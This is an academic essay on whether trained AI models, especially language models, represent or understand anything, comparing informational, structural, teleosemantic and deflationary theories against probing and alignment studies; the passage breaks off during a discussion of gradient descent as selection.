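# Do trained AI models represent or understand anything? Content-based, teleosemantic and deflationary answers

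## What is being asked when we ask whether a model represents or understands?

An artificial neural network is a computer system that learns to perform a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Researchers often describe trained networks in mental terms. They report that a network represents the board of a game, the date of an event or the truth of a sentence, and some people say that the best systems understand what they read. Whether these statements are literally true or just convenient shorthand depends on what representation is, which philosophers were debating long before language models existed.

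Answers fall into two broad families. On a content-based account, an internal state represents something only if some real relation ties the state to what it is about, and the theorist must say which relation. On a deflationary account, no such special relation exists, and people describe internal states in terms of what the states are about because the description helps them explain something.

### How a network turns an input into an output

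A network consists of layers of simple units, and each connection between units has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight on that connection, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes on the result. An activation is the list of numbers that one layer computes for one input to the network.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, the model first assigns each token a list of numbers, which each layer then revises in light of the other tokens. In the transformer, the dominant design, an operation called attention does much of this revising by mixing into each token's list some information from the others, weighted by relevance. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can add information from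 "class" to the numbers for "it". Finally, the model gives a probability for every possible next token.

During training, a loss function measures how badly the network did on an example, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. This is repeated over millions or billions of examples. A language model is first trained to predict the next token of a text, and developers then train it further on sample conversations and people's rankings of its answers. After training, the weights ordinarily stay fixed, while the activations are computed anew for every input. Nobody in this process decides what a given activation should stand for, which is why we can ask whether it stands for anything.

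### A noun taken for a verb

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, imagines an error by BERT, an early transformer, after extra training to sort sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical ones. The model labels "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it mistook the noun "waltzes" for a verb. Harding adds that any true explanation would be far more complicated. But this type of explanation is very common, and we can ask what would make it true.

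Real models show related effects with garden-path sentences, whose opening words invite a reading that later words rule out. In a sentence that begins "The woman brought the sandwich", "brought" is probably the main verb, but the words could also describe a woman who was brought a sandwich. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) compares the probabilities that Pythia-70m, a small language model, gave to continuations fitting each reading. The model favoured the misleading reading in two of three sentence structures. *Priors in Time* (2025) comes closer to Harding's confusion. It compares sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is the verb, with 50 unambiguous controls such as "The sailors man the boat". Some of the codes extracted from the model's activations differed sharply between the two groups, while another component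 barely differed. So a trace of the ambiguity appears under some ways of breaking down the activations but not others, and neither result settles whether anything in the model means "verb".

The researcher's explanation of BERT's error involves a vehicle and a content. The vehicle is the physical or computational state that supposedly represents something, here an activation at some layer. The content is what the vehicle is about, or how it represents things as being, here that "waltzes" is a verb. Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, ties content to a "satisfaction condition", the condition under which the state represents accurately. Only the vehicle affects what the model does, because the later layers multiply and add the numbers they receive regardless of what anyone takes them to mean.

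Harding locates the vehicle by cutting the network in two. The layers below the cut turn a sentence s into an activation h(s), and the layers above it turn h(s) into an answer. The vehicle for part of speech is the whole pattern of these activations across the task's sentences, and a single h(s) can be right or wrong about its own sentence. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues that one network may contain several kinds of vehicle, and distinguishes the contents stored in its weights from those of its activations. A claim that a model has stored the capital of France would naturally concern its weights, whereas BERT's supposed mistake about "waltzes" is a temporary event in its activations.

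Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of networks, often use "feature" for both vehicle and content. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* points out that a feature in their papers is sometimes a dog's snout in a picture and sometimes the neuron that responds to snouts. The essay reserves "content" for the thing outside the model. This definition works well for snouts but less well for "waltzes", because the sentence contains no such verb that could be the content. Egan's definition handles this case better, since a state can have a satisfaction condition that nothing satisfies.

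A vehicle misrepresents when its content is false of the case at hand. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) contrasts representation with the kind of information that smoke carries about fire. Such information is whatever one can learn from a thing's causal history, so it is always true. A representation, however, can be false and still be a representation, just as a mistaken weather forecast is still a forecast.

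The possibility of error also matters for explanation. On Harding's account, an activation is incorrect if it leads the later layers to treat the input as having a property that it lacks. BERT could have failed on "waltzes" for another reason. Perhaps the activation registered a noun, and the later layers used it poorly. The two explanations lead to different predictions. If the researcher is right that the activation wrongly represented a verb, then shifting it from "verb" to "noun", and changing nothing else, should correct the answer. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves the possibility of error out of its criteria for representation, on the ground that representation and misrepresentation alone explain nothing. That position concerns how to diagnose representations, so one can accept it and still hold that representations are sometimes wrong.

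Theories of content also have difficulty explaining error. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, retell a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a horse in poor light triggers the internal state that dogs normally trigger. To call this a mistake, we need a reason to say that the state means "dog" rather than "dog, or horse in poor light", because under the second meaning there is no mistake.

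### Two senses of "representation"

In machine learning, a representation is roughly any internal encoding of data that a model can use for some operation. In a well-known 2015 article, Yann LeCun and colleagues define deep learning as a family of "representation-learning" methods, in which each layer re-encodes the output of the previous layer at a slightly more abstract level. In an image classifier, early layers may respond to edges and later ones to parts of objects. Harding observes that engineers often use the word as a synonym for "intermediate activation". Every network has representations in that sense, so saying that a particular network has them doesn't distinguish it from any other.

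Philosophers of cognitive science use a stronger sense of "representation", in which a representation is about something, can be wrong, and helps explain what the system does. The explanation has to support claims about what would otherwise have happened, such as that the system would have failed at the task if it had not represented a particular property. The researcher who blames BERT's error on a misread noun needs this stronger sense, because pointing out that BERT has activations would not explain the error.

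Landau and Keren accept the engineering sense but object to arguments that move from it to the philosophical one. Their example is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues put forward in 2024. Two models are "aligned" if pairs of inputs that have similar activations in one model also tend to have similar activations in the other. Huh and colleagues found that alignment grows as models become larger and more capable, and they proposed that the models are converging on the structure of a single underlying reality. Alignment is a relation between encodings, but this conclusion, at least on its stronger reading, is about what the encodings represent. Landau and Keren reply that the same evidence fits a more modest claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. Their reply shows that alignment alone cannot establish that the activations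 are about the world, but it leaves open whether they are.

### Whether a state represents, what it represents, and whether the system understands

People who ask whether a model "really" represents or understands anything may be asking any of several questions, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

We can ask whether a state is a representation at all and, if it is, what it represents. The first question is whether the state plays a role in the system that makes it a representation, or is merely an effect of the input or a link in a causal chain. On the second question, an activation thought to mark "waltzes" as a verb might instead mark it as a word ending in "-es", and a vision model's state thought to represent dogs might instead represent fluffy-looking things. Egan illustrates the difference between the questions with a machine that adds. One mapping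 identifies which of its physical states count as numerals, and another assigns numbers to those numerals. Under the two mappings together, the states for 2 and 3 cause the state for 5. Each mapping needs its own justification.

Whether the whole system understands is a separate question. Harding limits her criteria to the subpersonal level, meaning the components of a system and the properties of inputs that they represent. People ordinarily attribute understanding, like belief, to a whole person or animal. Even if a component of BERT represented parts of speech flawlessly, it would not follow that BERT understands English. It is also disputed whether understanding requires such internal representations. Some philosophers think we can attribute beliefs to a system based on its behaviour, without first finding any internal state that carries them.

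### Three uses of "deflationary"

The word "deflationary" describes views in three separate debates, and a person can accept one of these views and reject the others.

Frances Egan uses "deflationary" for a view about what people do when they ascribe content. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* (2026), she denies that calling a mental or neural state a representation presupposes a special relation between the state and what it is about. On her view, the ascription is a "gloss", an informal description that serves some explanatory purpose. This view is the main subject here, and from now on "deflationary" on its own refers to it.

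Philosophers of science also use "deflationary" for a view about scientific models, such as a physicist's model of the atom. *Deflationary representation, inference, and practice* contrasts this view with "substantive" approaches, which analyse a concept in terms of some property or relation that explains how people use it. A deflationist about truth relies only on the platitudes that govern the word "true", and a deflationist about scientific models takes a similar approach. Mauricio Suárez's version, in *An inferential conception of scientific representation*, sets only two necessary conditions. Representation must run in one direction, from model to target, and the model must allow people to draw inferences about the target. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation*, substantive accounts consider only the model and its target, whereas deflationary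 and pragmatic accounts add an agent who uses the model to stand for the target. We can't simply apply this to neural networks, because a physicist reasons with a model of the atom, whereas BERT's activations affect its answers whether or not anyone is looking at them.

In discussions of language models, "deflationary" usually signals scepticism about machine minds. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) define an inflationist as someone who holds that at least some attributions of mental states to language models are accurate or appropriate, and a deflationist as someone who denies this. They cite Emily Bender and Alexander Koller as deflationists about the understanding of meaning, and Anders Søgaard as an inflationist about it.

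Egan's view applies to human thoughts about Paris or Napoleon as much as to anything in a machine, so it implies no such scepticism. A follower of Egan could ascribe content to a language model wherever doing so helped to explain the model. But someone who believes that a real relation fixes content may deny that language models have any, on the grounds that the models lack that relation.

### Who holds what

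Egan sorts content-based accounts by the relation they pick out. Informational accounts, which she traces to Fred Dretske and Fodor, start from what causes a state or what the state carries information about. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) applies this idea to language models and finds no special barrier to their representing the world if representing is carrying information. Structural accounts, which Robert Cummins, William Ramsey and Oron Shagrir have developed, appeal to a map-like correspondence, in which relations among internal states mirror relations among the things represented. Teleosemantic accounts make content depend on a state's function, which is what evolution or learning selected it to do. Ruth Millikan founded this family, and Karen Neander and Nicholas Shea are among its later members. Mollo and Millière argue that later stages of training, such as tuning on human preferences,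 can give a language model's internal states the function of representing the world beyond the text. Harding intends her criteria to be usable by adherents of several of these theories.

Egan is the main figure on the deflationary side. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, presents Egan's position as an alternative to both realism about representation and fictionalism, the view that talk of content is a useful fiction, though Egan is a realist about vehicles.

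The debate about understanding and belief has different camps. Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, since nothing in its training connects words with the world. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reply that meaning comes largely from the roles concepts play in relation to one another, and that text contains plenty of evidence about those roles. Interpretivists hold that a system has beliefs or understanding if treating it as having them explains and predicts its behaviour well enough. Millière and Buckner place Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever close to this position, since Cappelen and Dever would attribute a whole network of mental states to language models based on what the models do in conversation. Grzankowski and colleagues defend a more modest inflationism. They would attribute knowledge, beliefs and desires to models under certain conditions,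 but they urge greater caution about consciousness. Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein find good evidence that language models have internal representations, but think it is debatable whether these amount to beliefs, partly because a model's answers change with the wording of the prompt.

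## Is it enough that a model's states correlate with the world or mirror its structure?

Informational accounts of representation start from the way smoke carries information about fire. Dretske set a strict standard for this in the early 1980s. A signal carries the information that something is a dog only if, given the signal, the probability that it is a dog is one.

### The disjunction problem, with numbers

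An image classifier can illustrate Fodor's puzzle about the badly lit horse. Suppose we show the network 500 photographs of dogs and 500 of horses, with 25 of the horses in poor light. One unit becomes active for every dog, for the 25 badly lit horses and for nothing else. We would like to say that the unit means "dog" and that it was wrong 25 times.

The correlations fit "dog or badly lit horse" better than "dog". When the unit is active, the probability that the photograph shows a dog is 500 in 525, or about 95%. The probability that it shows a dog or a badly lit horse is 100%. Dretske's standard requires 100%, so the unit carries the second piece of information but not the first. If we relax the standard to 95%, "dog" qualifies, but so do "dog or badly lit horse" and "animal". We could also ask for the property that is present whenever the unit is active and absent whenever it isn't. That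 excludes "dog" and "animal" and leaves "dog or badly lit horse", and on that reading the unit has never made a mistake.

Fodor called this the disjunction problem. A theory based on correlation alone can always treat whatever causes a state's mistakes as part of what the state represents. Landau and Keren mention a related difficulty about the causal chain from the dog to the unit. The unit correlates with the light reflected from the dog, and with the image that light forms, at least as well as it does with dogs.

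Dretske's own solution was to let the learning period fix the content. If the training photographs included no badly lit horses, then only dogs activated the unit during training, and it is an error when a badly lit horse activates it later. Fodor replied that a badly lit horse would have activated the unit during training too, had anyone shown it one. This reply is weaker for a classifier trained on labelled data, because the training algorithm would have adjusted the weights to correct the error. But this defence relies on the correction, rather than the correlation, to fix the content, which is already a step towards teleosemantics.

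### Structural correspondence and why it is cheap

Structural accounts concern a whole set of states together. Let V be a set of internal states with a relation R among them, and let W be a set of other things with a relation S. A structural correspondence is a function f from V to W such that, for any two states a and b in V, R holds between a and b exactly when S holds between f(a) and f(b). In practice the match is approximate, and researchers measure how close it is.

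R and S need not be the same relation. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) gives the example of place cells, neurons in a rat's hippocampus that fire when the rat is in a particular location. Cells for neighbouring places have strong excitatory connections, so the strength of a connection mirrors how close the places are. In some models of route planning, the rat's brain uses these connections to find the shortest way to a goal. The account also allows for error, since a map with one town in the wrong place is still a map of the region.

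Correspondences are very easy to find. Take five activations and order them by their value along some direction, from a1 up to a5. Now take a mug, a key, a stapler, a coin and a lamp, and pair them with the activations in any of the 120 possible ways. The relation "comes before" holds between ten ordered pairs of activations. We can define a relation S that holds between just the ten matching pairs of objects (mug and key, mug and stapler, and so on), so the pairing preserves structure by construction. The mathematician Max Newman made this objection in 1928 to Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. If we know only that some relation with a certain structure exists among some things, we know nothing about them except how many there are. Hilary Putnam later made related arguments about reference and computation.

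Requiring real relations such as "is lighter than", instead of a mere list of pairs like S, only partly solves the problem. Any five objects of different weights can be ordered by weight, and probably also by age, price and distance from the door, so the five activations correspond to all of these orders at once. Williams accepts that an account based on correspondence alone would count any structure as a representation, with hopelessly indeterminate content.

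Experiments on language models are less exposed to Newman's objection, because the researcher fixes the pairing and the relation in advance. For example, the activation for "Cleopatra" is paired with Cleopatra, and the relation is the order in which people died. A random ordering of five people would have only a 1 in 120 chance of matching. But researchers usually look for the right direction in the activations by training a probe, a small model that reads a property from them, and this restores much of the freedom to find a match. Activations have thousands of dimensions, so some direction will put almost any five points in any order. A probe's success is therefore weak evidence unless it also works on names that weren't used to train it.

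### Colour words

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, asked whether models trained only on text arrange colour words the way people see colours. They took the 18 most common colour names from a survey in which 51 people named 330 colour samples. They located each colour in CIELAB, a coordinate system in which distance reflects how different two colours look. Then they ran the words, mostly inside sentences, through three early transformers, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, and recorded the activations.

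This gave them two tables of similarities between the 18 colours, one from the activations and one from CIELAB. They compared the tables using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if both tables rank the similarities in the same order and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated. With sentences sampled from the web, the best layer of BERT scored 0.26 and the best layer of ELECTRA scored 0.25. Ignoring ties, a score of 0.26 means that the tables agree on about 63% of comparisons, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was no longer statistically significant when Abdou and colleagues shuffled the colours' coordinates.

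The correspondence is real but modest, and much simpler methods find most of it. fastText, which gives each word the same list of numbers in every sentence, scored 0.23. Counts of which words occur within three words of a colour term scored 0.17. Abdou and colleagues also fitted linear maps from the word representations to the colour coordinates, and compared the variance explained with that for shuffled coordinates. The difference was 0.74 to 0.78 for BERT and ELECTRA in sentences, and 0.72 for fastText. They consider the transformers markedly better than the counts, but the transformers' lead over fastText is small.

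### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used larger models and far more data. They ran the names of 39,585 places around the world through the Llama-2 models, recorded the activations at the last token of each name, and fitted a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude. They did the same for smaller regions and for dates, including the years in which 37,539 historical figures died. They scored each probe by R², the share of the variation it accounted for among names it was not fitted to. For the largest model (70 billion parameters), R² was 0.91 for places worldwide and 0.84 for years of death, but only 0.36 for places in New York City. More flexible probes did hardly any better.

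Gurnee and Tegmark raise a doubt about their own result. A model might have one feature for being in France, another for being in Japan and so on, with no geometry connecting them. A probe could multiply each feature by the latitude of its country and add up the results, which would put every place at the centre of its country. The map would then come from the probe, because the model would encode only which country each place is in.

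To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the probe's training data. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. Guessing would give 0.5. Leaving out a country raised the error for the largest model from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe tended to place the missing countries in the right direction but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has learned the geometry itself, and note that features for regions that cross national borders could produce the same result. In a separate experiment, fixing one neuron's value in the smallest Llama-2 model changed the decade that the model predicted for a song, a film and a book.

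They took their findings as evidence against the view that language models learn only an enormous collection of superficial statistics. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* likewise treats the maps as a sign of something beyond statistical association. Later work has made this inference harder to defend. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) applies probes to fixed, fastText-style word vectors, and the probes still recover information about where places are and when people lived. The words most similar to the names of southern places included "mozambican", "madagascar" and "dengue", which suggests how a probe could tell north from south without anything we would call a map.

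*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) offers an explanation based on how often words occur together in text. For two place names, this depends mainly on how far apart the places are, and for two words for times, on how far apart the times are. The paper proves that in simple word-embedding models this pattern is enough to produce geometry from which a linear probe can read coordinates, and it finds the predicted patterns in larger models. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues, 2026) recovers chronological and geographical order with simple projections of a model's output embeddings, without training a probe.

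A readable map can come from word counts, so finding one in Llama-2 is not evidence that the model has gone beyond them, though it may have. The contrast between "mere statistics" and "the real world" also looks badly drawn, because people tend to write about neighbouring places together, which gives the statistics of place names a geographical structure. If a model's activations match both the statistics and the geography, we still have to ask which of the two they represent.

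### The octopus

Bender and Koller use a thought experiment to defend their view that text alone cannot teach meaning. As Williams retells it, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at finding patterns, and it learns which signals tend to follow which. It then breaks the cable and answers one of the islanders itself, with messages much like those the other would have sent. When the islander writes about coconuts, the octopus may reply sensibly, but it has never come across a coconut and cannot connect the signal with the fruit. Bender and Koller think a language model is in the same position.

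They were writing about the understanding of language, but the argument applies equally to internal representations. It is strongest if causal or informational contact with coconuts is the only way to represent them. A defender of informational accounts could reply that the octopus has indirect contact with coconuts, since its internal states correlate with the word "coconut" and the word correlates with coconuts. Williams doubts this will work, because people so often talk about things that are absent, past or imaginary. Even if the correlation were strong, the problem of the causal chain would return, because the word always comes between the model and the fruit, and the model's states will correlate with the word at least as well as with the fruit.

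Structural correspondence seems to allow a model to represent things it has had no contact with. Anders Søgaard has used this idea to answer Bender and Koller. If the internal states of the octopus in their thought experiment mirror relations among things on the island, perhaps those states represent those things.

### Williams's answer: the model must exploit the correspondence

Williams thinks this is too quick. When a model's activations correspond to a structure in the world, we have to consider two rival explanations. The correspondence could be a coincidence, and Newman's objection shows that such coincidences are easy to find. It could also be a by-product. For example, the model may rely on a correspondence between its activations and how people use colour words, and that usage happens to mirror the colours themselves. Tests on unseen names make coincidence unlikely for the places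 and dates, but they don't rule out a by-product.

Williams holds that a correspondence grounds content only if the system exploits it. This requirement, which he takes largely from Nicholas Shea, has two parts.

For an internal structure to represent something, later processing must be causally sensitive to the relations within that structure. Neurons differ slightly in colour, and their shades surely map onto something in the person's surroundings, but the shades represent nothing because nothing in the brain responds to them. The system's success at its task must also depend on how closely the internal structure matches the external one. Distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's brain used those internal distances, the asteroids would not help explain how it catches flies.

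There is some evidence of causal sensitivity in language models. Williams cites a 2024 study by Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick of how models name capital cities. At certain layers, the model adds a particular vector to the activation for "Poland", and the answer becomes "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector to the activation for "China", the model tended towards "Beijing". The method is unreliable and had no effect in 37% of cases. Still, if a model uses the same vector to get from many countries to their capitals, a relation between activations affects what it does.

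Whether a correspondence contributes to success depends on the task. This brings back the objection from the octopus example, since a text-only model takes in and produces only text, and it is hard to see how its success could depend on anything else. Williams replies that we can describe the same behaviour as different tasks. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but succeeded if its task is to predict what people will write.

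Williams chooses between these descriptions by looking at what training reinforced. Training to predict the next token rewards probable text, whether or not it is true. Later training on human ratings can reward answers for being truthful, and a model trained this way may have the task of getting facts right. Even a model without this later training might represent real geography as an intermediate step. For example, it could imitate a writer who is bad at geography by starting from the correct capital and then changing it to a wrong answer.

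Williams proposes an experiment to find out whether a model uses its correspondence with the world or with the statistics of text. Researchers would alter the geometry of the activations at some layer, bringing it closer to the real structure in one condition and to the text statistics in another. They would then see which change improved performance more. This works only if the two structures differ somewhere, which they probably do. For example, "Australia" may well occur more often with "Sydney" than with the country's capital, "Canberra".

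The nearest thing to this so far is *More than Correlation* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2023). Chen and colleagues trained probes to read coordinates from the activations of DeBERTa and GPT-Neo, then pushed the activations towards or away from the values that the probe associated with a city's true location. Pushing them away made the models much worse at identifying a city's country, and pushing them closer helped slightly. Williams points out that both models had learned only to predict text, so he would score their answers by probability rather than truth. He also notes that Chen and colleagues did not test a rival correspondence with the statistics of text. Another problem is that a model could identify a city's country from a simple list-of-countries feature, a possibility that worried Gurnee and Tegmark. Pushing activations along the latitude direction might damage that feature even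 if the model never uses latitude.

### Does this answer the octopus?

Williams shows that working only with text does not, in principle, prevent a model from exploiting a match with the world. Exploitation requires that the match explain success at a task, not that the model have senses or a body.

It is less clear that his experiment could settle the matter for a model that has only learned to predict text. Such a model succeeds by matching text, so the structure of text seems bound to explain its success at least as well as geography does. An exception might be found where the training data have gaps. Suppose the data never mention two villages together. Counts of how often their names occur together would not help a model predict that a traveller from one to the other drives north, but the villages' positions would. If bringing the activations closer to the real map improved such predictions,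 simple word counts would not explain the improvement.

A sceptic could instead appeal to a richer structure, made up of everything that people would write about the two villages if the subject came up. That structure matches the real map wherever people know their geography, and where they are mistaken, a model that predicts text does better by following the mistake. An experiment like Williams's could not easily separate this structure from the world. But the model was trained only on what people did write. It has to infer what else they would have written, and keeping track of where the villages are is an efficient way to do that. This seems to me a reason to think that some text-only models could represent places, though it is not yet evidence that any particular model does.

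For models trained on human ratings, the weak point is that the raters can be wrong. If they hadn't heard about Kraków either, they would keep approving "Warsaw", so one could say that training rewards what raters believe rather than what is true.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The evidence so far compares one model with the world, but *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) compares models with one another. It summarises each model by its kernel, a table of the inner products of its activations for every pair of inputs, and measures the alignment of two models by how closely their kernels agree.

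In their main experiments, Huh and colleagues identified the items nearest to each input according to each model, and measured the share of these neighbours that the two models had in common. To compare vision models with language models, they gave the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions, then checked whether pictures that were neighbours for one had captions that were neighbours for the other. Better language models aligned better with vision models. The highest score was 0.16 out of a possible 1. With 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours each, that would be an average of between one and two shared neighbours out of ten, while chance would give about one in a hundred for a single pair of layers. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

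Their reason for thinking that the models are converging on reality is a mathematical argument about an idealised world. The world consists of discrete events, and each kind of observation, whether a picture or a sentence, corresponds one-to-one with the events. Certain models learn to distinguish observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. Up to a constant, the best possible kernel for such a model is the pointwise mutual information

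K(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ],

which measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would if they were independent. One-to-one observations preserve probabilities, so pictures and sentences yield the same kernel. As an illustration, Huh and colleagues worked out an arrangement of colours from how often the colours occur together in photographs. It came out roughly the same as the arrangement from text, and both resembled human colour perception.

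Real observations are not one-to-one with events. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that no picture conveys the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech". They also found that more detailed captions align better with pictures, as we would expect if short captions lose information. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that a statistical model of reality, in Huh and colleagues' sense, is not itself a representation, so representations cannot converge on it. I think this affects the wording more than the mathematics, since the argument has kernels converging on a kernel. It matters more here that this kernel is a table of co-occurrences. Even in the ideal case, then, the kernels converge on co-occurrence statistics, and a correspondence with the world could be a by-product.

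Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that measurement problems can also make larger models look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they learned. Many similarity measures give positive scores even for unrelated random activations, and these scores rise with the number of dimensions relative to the number of inputs. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs.

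To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched their pictures, and repeated the whole procedure many times, including the search for the best layers. They then counted only the similarity above a threshold that shuffled data rarely exceed. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction reduced the correlation between linear centred kernel alignment, a measure that compares whole kernels, and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For the neighbour measure, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly become alike in which items they place near each other, but not in the distances between them, and name this weaker claim after Aristotle.

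Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that correcting a maximum over layers can itself remove a trend. When they compared models at a fixed middle or final layer, the corrected whole-kernel measure still trended in the same direction with language-model size. They regard global convergence as an open question.

Landau and Keren's objection would stand even if all of Huh and colleagues' measurements were right. In the earlier example, a unit is active for 500 dogs and 25 badly lit horses. If a second network with a different design had a unit that was active for exactly the same photographs, the two units would be perfectly aligned. The alignment would be the same whether both units meant "dog" and were wrong 25 times, or both meant "dog or badly lit horse" and were never wrong. Agreement between networks makes it less likely that a pattern is a quirk of one of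 them, but it doesn't establish what the pattern is about.

Landau and Keren also support their argument by citing Gröger and colleagues as showing that larger models contain more accidental correlations between activations and properties of the world. This isn't quite what Gröger and colleagues showed, since their correction concerns accidental similarity between two models, but the argument from the disjunction problem doesn't depend on it. Landau and Keren think that to say what a state represents, researchers must find out how it contributes to success and failure at a task, and what the later parts of the network do with it. Kernel alignment compares only the activations, without considering a task or the later parts of the network.

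## Does training give a model's states the functions that teleosemantics requires?

If a state's content depends on how the state contributes to success, as Landau and Keren suggest, something has to determine what counts as success, since an engineer and a user might name different tasks for the same network. In teleosemantic theories, the state's history determines this, because a state's function is to do whatever led a selection process to keep states of its kind.

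### How a function makes error possible

Animals still have hearts because pumping blood kept their ancestors alive, so pumping is a function of the heart. The thumping noise a heart makes is a side effect, because it made no difference to their survival. A diseased heart that can no longer pump still has the function of pumping, which is why we can call it defective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of the pineal gland, which has the function of secreting melatonin even in a person whose gland cannot secrete any. The standard for what the gland should do comes from facts about the past, so it doesn't depend on what anyone wants.

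In the 1970s, Larry Wright proposed that X has the function Z if Z results from X being there and X is there because it does Z. This definition is too broad. Suppose a man grips an electrified pole and the current prevents him from letting go. His grip lets the current flow through him, and the current explains why he is still gripping, so on Wright's definition the grip has the function of letting the current through. Many philosophers exclude such cases by requiring a process of selection, but they disagree about which processes qualify.

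A frog shoots its tongue at passing flies and sometimes at specks of dirt. Selection preserved the brain state that triggers the tongue because it led to swallowed flies. Catching specks never helped a frog, so on a teleosemantic theory specks aren't part of what the state represents, and the frog makes a mistake when a speck triggers it. A theory based on correlation alone might have to include specks, because they trigger the state too.

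### Three theories and a rain feature

Suppose a language model has a feature that is active in text about rain. The sentence "We ran in from the garden, soaked" activates it, and later layers then raise the probability of words such as "umbrella". The feature might represent that it is raining, that words related to rain are likely to come next, or that raters will approve of the answer.

In some cases, one of these contents is true and another is false. If a diarist invents a storm on a dry day, rain-words are likely although there was no rain. Someone writing during a downpour may write only about dinner. If popular accounts wrongly say it rained during an old battle, raters may approve of an answer that mentions the mud. The first content also needs a place and a time. A frog's state concerns whatever is in front of the frog, but a language model has no surroundings in that sense, so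 "it is raining" has to mean that it is raining in the situation the text is about.

Ruth Millikan looks at whatever uses the state, which she calls its consumer. When a honeybee dances, the consumers are the bees that watch and fly off to find nectar. They succeed in the usual way only if there is nectar at the place that corresponds to the dance, so the dance represents nectar at that place. The consumers of the rain feature are the later layers, and in pre-training their job is to give a high probability to the token that actually comes next. They do this equally well with the invented diary and an honest one, which favours the content "rain-words are likely next". We could instead say that the consumer is a person who reads the model's answer and takes an umbrella. Rain would then matter to success, but we would need a reason to think that such people's success shaped the feature, as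 the bees' success shaped the dance.

Karen Neander explains a state's content by what causes the state. On her theory, a sensory state represents whatever the system has the function of responding to by going into that state. The frog's state therefore represents something small, dark and moving, whereas on Millikan's theory it represents something closer to "frog food". Because a response comes after its cause, the rain feature cannot be a response to later words or to raters' later approval. It could be a response to the words so far, or to rain that led somebody to write them. Neander says a state can represent the more distant of two causes if the system responds to the nearer one as a means of responding to the other, as a frog responds to light as a means of responding to prey. In pre-training, however, responding to rain has no benefit beyond the benefit of responding to words. Her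 theory therefore suggests that the feature represents something about the passage so far, perhaps that it is the kind of passage in which people mention rain.

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, starts from a system's task functions, which are outcomes that it achieves robustly across varied conditions and that some process, such as natural selection or learning with feedback, has stabilised. A state represents the condition whose correlation with it directly explains how the system achieves these outcomes, without relying on a further correlation. Correspondences can play the same role as correlations. Suppose a feature of a language model correlates with rain. If the outcome is accurate prediction of text, this correlation helps only because rain goes with words about rain, so the feature's correlation with those words is the direct explanation. The correlation with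 rain directly explains success if the outcome is instead a true answer about the weather.

"Raters will approve" is a poor candidate for the feature's content on all three theories. The feature is active before bad answers about rain as well as good ones, so it doesn't track approval. If reinforcement by approval were enough to make approval a feature's content, the features for snow, verbs and polite greetings would have that content too. Natural selection similarly favours states that help animals reproduce, but nobody concludes that all of these states mean "this will help you reproduce". A better rival to "it is raining" is "people believe that it is raining", because raters tend to reward answers that match their beliefs.

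### Is gradient descent a form of selection?

Teleosemantics requires a selection process, but not necessarily evolution. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Papineau appeals to learning, and Dretske to conditioning. Justin Garson would accept processes that retain some things and not others, even if nothing is copied. However, the process must not depend on anyone's intentions, or the theory would be explaining one mind's contents by another's.

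Gradient descent is the usual algorithm for adjusting a network's weights to reduce the loss. Take the connection from the rain feature to the output "umbrella", and treat it as direct. Let a be the feature's activation and p the probability that the model gives to "umbrella". Let y be 1 if "umbrella" is the next token and 0 if it isn't. With the usual loss function, the weight changes by

Δw = η (y − p) a,

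where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. If a is 2, p is 0.1 and η is 0.01, the weight rises by 0.018 when "umbrella" follows and falls by 0.002 when it doesn't. These changes balance if "umbrella" follows one such passage in ten. In this simple case, then, training pushes the weight towards the value at which the model's probability matches the word's actual frequency.

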